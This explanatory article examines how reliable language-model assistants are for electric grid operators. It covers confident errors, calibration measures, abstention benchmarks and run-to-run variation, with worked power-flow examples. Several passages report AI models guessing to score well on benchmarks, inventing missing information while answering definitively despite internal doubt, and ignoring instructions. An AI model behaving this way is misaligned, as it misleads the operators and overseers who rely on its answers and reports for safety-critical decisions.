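# How reliable are language-model assistants for electric grid operators? Confident errors, unpredictable answers and the evidence behind accuracy claims

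## What do grid operators decide, and where do language-model assistants come in?

Language-model assistants for grid operators are software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer questions or carry out tasks for the people who run an electric power network. "Grid operator" covers both the control-room staff who keep the network balanced and within its limits and the organisation that employs them. Since about 2024, grid operators, research laboratories and software vendors have built assistants to look up procedures, sort alarms and run network studies. The assistants' reliability is an open question because a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one, and the same question can get a different answer on another day. How much harm either problem could do depends on the decision the answer is used for.

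### The work of a control room

A power network stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026) describes how the company's operators manage the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. They hold the system's frequency at 60 cycles per second by directing power stations to raise or lower their output, starting with the cheapest. They also watch the transmission lines for overload and work through hundreds of "what-if" scenarios for the day ahead. They train for eight weeks a year.

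Two computer systems supply most of the information operators see. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) gathers measurements and carries commands, and the energy management system (EMS) computes the network's present state and the state that would follow a fault. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *eGridGPT*, a report from the US laboratory now named the National Laboratory of the Rockies, that operators still rely heavily on experience and memory. The rules alone are a burden, since the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) ran to 1,926 pages and regional and company manuals brought the total to several thousand.

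Many of those rules concern operating limits on voltage, line loading or power transfer between areas. A line that carries too much power heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it. Most lines tolerate a moderate overload for a short time, so operators usually have minutes to correct a breach.

Engineers run a power flow to check whether a network is within its limits. This calculation gives voltages and line loadings from the network's layout, generation and demand. In simplified form, the flow on a line is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance (how strongly it opposes alternating current). If two lines join the same two places, they have the same angle difference, so a line with twice the reactance of the other carries half as much power. The full equations are nonlinear, and software solves them by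 repeated approximation.

Suppose three lines, A, B and C, connect a group of power stations to a city that draws 300 megawatts (MW). Line C has twice the reactance of A or B, and each line has a limit of 160 MW.

| Network condition | Line A (MW) | Line B (MW) | Line C (MW) | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 120 | 120 | 60 | Yes |
| A lost | – | 200 | 100 | No, B is 40 MW over |
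| B lost | 200 | – | 100 | No, A is 40 MW over |
| C lost | 150 | 150 | – | Yes |

With all three lines in service, nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong. But if A fails, B exceeds its limit, and if B then disconnects, C has to carry all 300 MW, nearly twice what it can bear. Someone who only added the limits of B and C would get 320 MW, more than the city needs, and declare the network safe. That is a false-safe conclusion, in which a dangerous condition is declared safe, or left out, without a supporting calculation. Operators can fix this problem by redispatch, which means changing how much power each station produces. If generators inside the city produce 60 MW, the lines need to bring in only 240 MW, and B would carry exactly 160 MW after the loss of A.

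The check in the table is a contingency analysis. Engineers write N-1 for the loss of one element and N-2 for the loss of two. In a network of 1,000 elements, a complete N-1 check takes 1,000 power-flow calculations and a complete N-2 check takes 499,500. Control rooms therefore automate the work and study only some of the two-element losses.

During a disturbance, the operator must decide which calculation to run and how to respond to the result. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes this process using psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decision-making. The operator notices alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour, then recalls a similar case, tests a response in a study or simulation, and issues instructions. Developers have proposed language-model assistants for each of these steps.

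### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to bring its probabilities closer to the patterns in that text. For example, "MW" would be very likely to follow "line B has a limit of 160". Generating an answer this way includes no separate step that solves the power-flow equations or checks the utility's rulebook.

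An article on AZoM, a science news site, about work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) attributes language models' errors to this training on probable sequences. It adds that the models do not really know what a word means. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute that claim, but grid operators don't need to settle it. Either way, they need a line's loading to be calculated, and a probable sentence about the loading can't replace that calculation.

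With retrieval, a search program fetches passages from a collection of documents, such as the operating procedures, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The answer can then cite these passages, which the operator can open. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe retrieval as a widely used way to reduce "hallucinations", by which they mean answers without grounding in a source. But the search may fetch the wrong passage, and the model still generates its answer token by token.

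With tool use, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "run the power flow without line A". A conventional program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. A system that does this over several steps is called an agent. In the three-line example, the 200 MW figure would come from the power-flow program, which computes it the same way every time. The model would still have to request the right case and report the number correctly.

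*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) recounts a 2026 panel of the IEEE Power & Energy Society at which PNNL's Alex Anderson described agents of this kind. They look for overloads and voltage violations, identify transfer paths, check generator settings and then rerun the contingency analysis on the action they recommend. Anderson also said that language models make up data classes and may ignore instructions, for example by writing a database query in the wrong language.

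### Uses in order of what an error would cost

An error is more serious the closer the output is to a physical action and the harder it is for the operator to notice what is missing. Errors in procedure lookup are the least serious, because the operator can usually read the cited page before acting.

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, has built an assistant for this purpose. Parran, in *Building Trust in LLMs*, explains that new operators need a long time to master the procedures and that veterans take their knowledge with them when they leave. The assistant uses retrieval over operator guides and procedures, and MISO measures its trustworthiness in five ways:

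- Answer correctness is whether the facts in the answer are true.
- Faithfulness is whether the cited passages justify the answer.
- Answer relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question.
- Context precision is the share of retrieved passages that help to produce a reference answer, one that serves as the standard. If the search fetches ten passages and four help, the score is 0.4.
- Context recall is the share of the necessary facts that the retrieved passages contain. If an answer needs four facts and the passages hold three, the score is 0.75.

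Context precision and context recall test the search, which helps developers find where an error began. An answer can be faithful but incorrect if it exactly follows a cited procedure that is out of date. None of the five measures tests whether the assistant gives the same answer twice, or whether it declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. Parran gives no scores and does not state whether operators use the assistant on shift.

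Alarm summaries carry more risk, because an operator who reads a summary instead of the alarm list may never see an alarm that the summary omits. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has built the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT). According to Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, it runs on the user's own computers and is funded by the US Department of Energy. Kroposki shows an illustrative exchange in which an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool reports lost measurements from several substations, overloaded lines and falling frequency. It then offers to restart the data link, rerun the power flow and redispatch generation, with a yes-or-no prompt for each. Because the tool goes from summarising alarms to proposing a control action in one exchange, a mistake in the summary could do as much harm as a mistaken redispatch.

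aLLarMa, an alarm assistant from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, keeps the data separate from the language model. EPRI (2026) presented it in a public webinar and offers a demonstration version online. A user asks a question in plain English and receives a table of results, a diagram of the network elements and an explanation from the model. EPRI claims that the separation, together with built-in guardrails, eliminates hallucinations, but it presented no test results for this claim. Separation can keep the model from making up an alarm record, but it would not by itself keep the model from misreading the question or misdescribing the table. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the engineering association CIGRE, presents the application as a tool for network analysis as well as alarms, and EPRI's 2026 version adds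 basic suggested actions.

In study automation, the assistant runs the calculations. The immediate danger is smaller because engineers often run studies days or months ahead, but if the assistant wrongly concludes that the grid can withstand the loss of a line, that error can enter an operating plan and stay there until the line fails. EPRI's Raphson, still in research trials, drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations, fixes simple problems in the grid model and writes the report. EPRI wants it to handle models with 150,000 buses (the connection points of a network) and to have auditing of its decisions built in. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind is a research system in which language-model agents also call network-analysis software.

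The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) makes the clearest claim of daily use. Owners of lines and power stations must ask permission to take equipment out of service, and CAISO, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day. CAISO's assistant, AI Genie, comes from the vendor Open Access Technology International (OATI). One agent reviews the requests overnight and flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* covers the project through July 2025, when CAISO staff were testing four agents one at a time. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of CAISO likewise described a prototype whose suggestions would remain advisory.

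By the time of the 2026 panel, Genie was live in production, according to Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI. He reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about a second each, and that procedure lookups now take seconds instead of minutes. Both results measure speed, which Latitude Media had already named as the project's first yardstick. Khuhro gives no figure for how many of Genie's flags were right or how many problems it missed. When an audience member asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing results with classical methods, validating each use separately, and keeping a human as a second line of defence. CAISO's reviewers keep the final say over every request.

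Recommending switching or redispatch is at the top of the scale, because the output is itself an instruction to change the network. eGridGPT, the National Laboratory of the Rockies' wider project, is meant for this use. In its design, a language model analyses procedures and suggests actions, a digital twin (a simulated copy of the network) tests them, and the system recommends the best one. Choi, Jain and colleagues left the decision with a human operator because, they argued, eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

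Their experiment was much more modest. They used Mistral 7B, a small language model, to match the different names that control rooms and planning departments often have for the same equipment. They then simulated one system event with the converted grid model. The flow on a major transmission path and the frequency at a 500-kilovolt bus closely matched the control room's own estimate. This is useful evidence about matching records, but it doesn't show whether the system would give sound advice in an emergency.

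| System | Main use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's assistant | Procedure lookup | Built with operators' help; no public statement of service |
| SEA-IT | Alarm summaries | Research prototype |
| aLLarMa | Alarm and data queries | Public demonstration |
| Raphson | Study automation | Research trials |
| GridMind | Study automation | Research prototype |
| AI Genie at CAISO | Outage review, procedure lookup | In service, according to its vendor |
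| eGridGPT | Recommended actions | Research prototype |

PJM and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) do not appear to have announced a language-model assistant for their control rooms. PJM's collaboration with Google and Tapestry, reported in Pennsylvania Business Report's *PJM joins Google, Tapestry to collaborate on using AI*, concerns requests to connect new power plants. In its *Request for Proposal for Generative AI Application Development Professional Services* (2026), ERCOT seeks staff to build chatbots and agents for business processes. Utility Analytics Week's *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid’s GridGPT* (2026) describes a tool for utility employees in general, with access to engineering databases, operational systems and call-centre procedures.

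### What holds back wider use

The first reason utilities give for caution is security. MISO had to settle questions of data confidentiality, legal compliance and security before it could get agreement for its assistant. Kroposki says that NERC's critical infrastructure rules currently allow no cloud service in the control room. PNNL disagrees at least in part, and Anderson pointed the 2026 panel to demonstrated ways of building cloud-based control-room applications that comply with the same rules. The dispute also affects reliability, because a utility that keeps everything on its own premises may have to run a smaller model than the one behind a published accuracy figure. That figure would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of its own product.

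Choi adds that the grid follows physical laws while a language model's output is probabilistic, and that extreme events may be unlike anything in the training data. Confidentiality agreements keep much of the relevant grid data from developers. He also asks how an AI system would fit into a profession that requires people to hold NERC certification.

Inconsistent output is another obstacle. At a 2026 industry conference, utility leaders discussed AI for field inspections, and T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* (2026) reports that repeatable performance did more for workers' confidence than perfect accuracy. But a tool that repeats the same mistake every time would also look dependable.

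Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, says the constraints on broader deployment are uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". To reconstruct this for a language-model assistant, investigators would need a record of the exact question, the model version, the retrieved passages, every request to other software and every result. Without that record, they could not tell whether a bad switching decision stemmed from the search, the model or the power-flow case.

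Regulators share this concern. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York is auditing its utilities' use of AI and that regulators believe growing use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. In Britain, Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) treats audit trails as an operational requirement for AI that works on network asset data, so that engineers can see what the system changed, why, and how reliable the change is likely to be. EPRI has begun a joint project, SAFERai.power, with more than 25 founding members, including MISO, PJM and NERC. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the project will produce templates in which both the vendor and the utility document an AI system's risks before it enters operational use.

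## Why does a language model give a wrong answer with confidence?

A language model gives confident wrong answers for two main reasons. Its training teaches it the usual form of an answer much better than it teaches rare facts, and developers mostly grade models in a way that rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give both reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence, or a confident error.

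### Common sentences and rare facts

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses a very large body of text. It rewards the model only for giving a high probability to the token that comes next in the text, and does not check whether a statement is true.

The method works well for patterns that recur in the training text, such as spelling, grammar and the layout of a switching order. But the order in which crews must open the breakers at one substation may appear in a single document, or in none that the developer could obtain. The same is true of one line's seasonal rating, the operating limit that applies in summer or in winter, when cold air lets the line carry more. The model may have processed thousands of sentences like "the winter rating is 175 MW" but none about the line in question. It then spreads its probability over many typical ratings, and the program selects one. The operator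 sees "175 MW" with no sign that 170 and 180 were almost as likely.

Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

To show that such errors are more than bad luck, the team compared generating a statement with judging one. Any language model can double as a judge. If there are E plausible wrong statements, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. The test for the judge is a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

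error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's output falls above the threshold with how often the training text does. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose a line's rating could plausibly be any of 101 values, one right and 100 wrong. A model that has learned only the range gives each value a probability of 1/101. That is below the threshold of 1/100, so the judge rejects every value, including the true rating, and gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 99%. The model's actual error rate is 100/101, or just over 99%.

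For facts that follow no pattern, the team also estimated how common such errors should be, using an idea from Alan Turing. If an engineer samples 1,000 alarm messages and 200 of them occur only once in the sample, the chance that the next message will be new is about 200/1,000, or 20%. The number of facts that occur only once in the training text likewise indicates how many facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some terms that shrink as the training set grows. For a well-calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

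Country capitals appear so often in the training text that models rarely get them wrong, but confidentiality agreements keep much of the material on ratings and switching orders out of that text entirely.

Confident errors have causes other than rarity. Models invent references even though people cite books and articles many times, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They class miscounted letters as a similar failure, because the model processes tokens rather than letters. A power-flow result made up from text plausibly belongs in the same class, because the correct result follows from a rule, and generating likely words is a poor way to apply it.

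The theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, so real error rates may be higher. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the framework this work builds on has no separate notion of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if it is in the source documents, so a superseded line rating in those documents would count as a fact.

Confident errors are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be much less useful than a language model. The theorems apply to a model immediately after pretraining, and developers can change its behaviour later.

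### What fluent wording reveals

Training can teach a model to write fluently without teaching it to calculate correctly, so fluent wording is no evidence that an answer is right. In the three-line network described earlier, losing line A puts 200 MW on line B, which has a limit of 160 MW. An assistant might write, "After the loss of line A, line B carries 150 MW, which is within its limit." The sentence is grammatical and uses the right terms, and 150 MW is the correct figure for the loss of line C. Only a power flow would expose the mistake, because the loading depends on the reactances of the lines, not on how engineers write.

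Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, found similar problems at Idaho National Laboratory with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked for the stiffness (Young's modulus) of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. The assistant answered about 211 gigapascals without mentioning temperature. That figure is correct at room temperature but falls to 125.5 at 2,000°F. When the researchers asked which factor mattered most, the assistant correctly named temperature. A line rating given without its season would have the same problem. The assistant also recommended a book on microreactors, naming three editors, but the book does not appear to exist.

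### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. This can reduce errors, but developers compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

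Under that rule, guessing can only raise a model's score. For example, a model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40. If it guesses, it gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong on average, which raises its expected score to 70. The benchmark therefore ranks the model higher when it guesses, although an operator would probably prefer that it decline.

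The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). So if developers want an answer only above a confidence of t, a wrong answer must cost

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) With a 9-point penalty, the expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points at 95% confidence and −2 points at 70% confidence.

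No single value of t suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that a wrong capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up acronym. A wrong operating limit also does more harm than a made-up acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can adjust to the stakes.

The experiment used SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table gives results for questions that did not mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores by subtraction.

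| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

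The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that leaderboards caused the overconfidence. Developers, including the company that employs three of the paper's four authors, remain free to train for something else. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, provides more direct evidence. It tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The models became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, as the incentive argument predicts, though the result concerns one family of models.

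Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer.

### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance.

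Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap is 25 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over the whole range of confidence. The tester sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group, and weights it by the number of answers n in the group:

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) × |share right − mean stated confidence|

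If the assistant also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 58 are right, the gap in that group is 2 points. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.135, or 13.5 points. This average doesn't show that nearly all of the gap comes from the more confident answers, which an operator would be most inclined to trust.

An assistant that states 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but an operator can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

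The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The assistant with 70 right answers at 95% confidence scores 0.27. It would have scored 0.21 if it had stated 70%. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.19, which is better than both and shows how heavily the score penalizes confident errors.

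Pretrained models' internal probabilities tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing this for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and note that later training can make a model less well calibrated. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, blames training that treats "I don't know" as no better than an error in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### What models state about their own confidence

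An operator usually can't see the model's internal probabilities and can only ask the assistant how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the reply is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. When Lybeck and colleagues asked their assistant about one of its answers, it said it was "highly confident" and gave a sensible reason. That answer was right, but the assistant could have said the same thing about a wrong one.

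*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) supports part of this objection. It asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 when answering questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers above 90, with an average of about 98, but about 82% were correct. A rule such as "accept anything above 90" would therefore have accepted nearly all of its errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, though the second result is based on only 118 answers.

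*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random baseline. Results generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, but newer models were not always better. Two models scored better than the human tester, so poor calibration is not inherent to language models.

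A model's stated confidence can also give some information about whether it will solve a very hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance level, so they ranked the problems better than chance but with many mistakes.

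*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests why the ratings are informative at all. After a model was trained to state calibrated confidence, it reported low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its accuracy did not fall. Analysis of its internal states indicated that a signal of uncertainty was already present after pretraining, and that the extra training made the stated confidence follow that signal more closely. A confidence figure can therefore be useful, but a utility would need to test how reliable it is for the particular product and kind of question.

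### Do newer models decline to answer more often?

People often reply that the problem is shrinking because newer models abstain more. OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* provides good evidence for this by comparing two small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower.

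An operator, however, sees only the answers the assistant gives. Of those, o4-mini got 76% wrong, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 54% wrong. The newer model did clearly better, but its answers were still more likely to be wrong than right on this deliberately difficult test.

The same calculation changes how the results look on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from the company Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) told the models to answer only if they were confident. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and the paper's sample wrong answer, "28.0 million Btu per short ton", is just as precise. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. The last two columns below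 are calculated from the published figures and leave out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. It declined far more questions than GPT-5 but also answered fewer correctly. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The questions were chosen to be hard for leading models, so these rates do not predict how often a model would be wrong in a control room. They do show that a vendor could quote a low hallucination rate for a product whose answers are mostly wrong.

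The trend is not steady either. Live in the Future, a secondary source, reports Artificial Analysis results for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. Its 57% accuracy was a record at the time, but its hallucination rate was close to 90%. If these figures are right, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was no more likely to decline to answer the rest.

A model can also abstain too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.7% because Llama abstained more. On the same benchmark, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Operators may soon stop using an assistant that declines half of their questions. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore counts productive and unnecessary abstentions separately and distinguishes both from policy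 refusals.

Some questions can't be answered correctly from the information supplied, as when an engineer asks whether a network will survive the loss of a line without giving the demand. AbstentionBench covers this case among others, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science problems. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to how often a model abstained when it should. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often invented the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when their answers didn't mention it.

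The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and another language model graded their answers, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. But later work on agents supports the same conclusion. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a study in which the best of 17 frontier models scored only 59.5% on a paired test of when to act and when to abstain, and in which abstention was largely independent of skill at the tasks. In the paper's own experiments, models were asked to predict things that nobody could know, such as short-term prices and rainfall. The share of cases in which a model committed to a prediction ranged from 0 to 100% across models, with no clear relation to capability.

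In those experiments, a single instruction was enough to make the models act consistently with their own judgement of what they could know. Kirichenko and colleagues also got models to abstain more often with a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every question, but they doubted that this fixed the underlying weakness. Two assistants built on the same model can therefore differ widely in how often they decline to answer, and a vendor can change that rate by editing the system prompt.

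## Why can the same question get different answers?

The same question can get different answers for four reasons. The program usually picks words partly at random. The arithmetic behind the word probabilities varies with server load. A small change in the input can change the answer. And a vendor can update a product without announcing it. An operator who sees two conflicting answers can't tell from the text which of these caused the difference.

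### Random choice of words

The program usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. In the three-line network described earlier, suppose an assistant without a power-flow program has written "After the loss of line A, line B is". If the model gives "within" a probability of 60% and "above" 40%, the assistant will call the network safe in about six runs out of ten and report the overload in the other four. The rest of the answer will tend to support whichever word was drawn, because the model generates it from the text so far.

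A setting called temperature controls the randomness. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, then

probability of the token = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

If the split is 60 to 40 at T = 1, it becomes 69 to 31 at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the program always picks the most probable token. In this example that is "within", so the assistant would be wrong every time, because losing line A overloads line B.

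Users can't always choose the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study of 15 models, notes that the reasoning models tested don't have that setting.

### Arithmetic that changes with server load

The same question usually gets different answers even at temperature 0, a setting that ought to make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large open model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

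The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If it keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

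Thinking Machines found that answers can vary because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. Many engineers instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same batch gives the same result every time. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so an operator could get one answer on a quiet night and another during a storm, when more people are using the server.

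The company fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A new processor or software version can still change the result.

The effect grows when an assistant works over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, using three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The runs still differed at temperature 0. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and reached different solutions, although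 the timing of the tools may have contributed.

Temperature 0 also lowered one model's score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B further trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks on one scaffold at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings.

### Wording, order and context

A model computes its probabilities from all the text it receives, so a change anywhere in that text can change the answer. The text includes the operator's question, the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any retrieved passages, in the order the search program supplies them. If one operator asks "Can we take line A out at 14:00?" and another asks "any problem w/ line A out 2pm", the answers may differ because the wording differs, and also because the search may retrieve different passages for each question.

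Some of this variation is correct. An assistant that reads live measurements should answer differently if the network has changed between two identical questions.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how wording alone affects accuracy. They had a language model rewrite each task five ways, keeping the meaning but imitating real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their prompt robustness score is the accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. These scores range from 0.76 to 0.96 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's current results. At 0.76, an agent that was right on 80% of the original tasks would be right on about 61% of the rewritten ones. Part of that drop could be due to the language model blurring details when it rewrote the tasks.

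Most agents coped better with tool faults, such as timeouts, and changes in data format, such as renamed fields, than with rewording. Rewording lowered performance less on *τ-bench* (2024), a simulation of customer service, than on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows so few valid actions that a slight misreading does limited damage. By the same reasoning, an assistant that chooses among a few standard studies may be less sensitive to wording than one that plans its own.

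### Changes by the vendor

A vendor can replace the model, edit the system prompt, rebuild the document index or update the connected software without renaming the product. A utility may then be using a different system from the one it tested.

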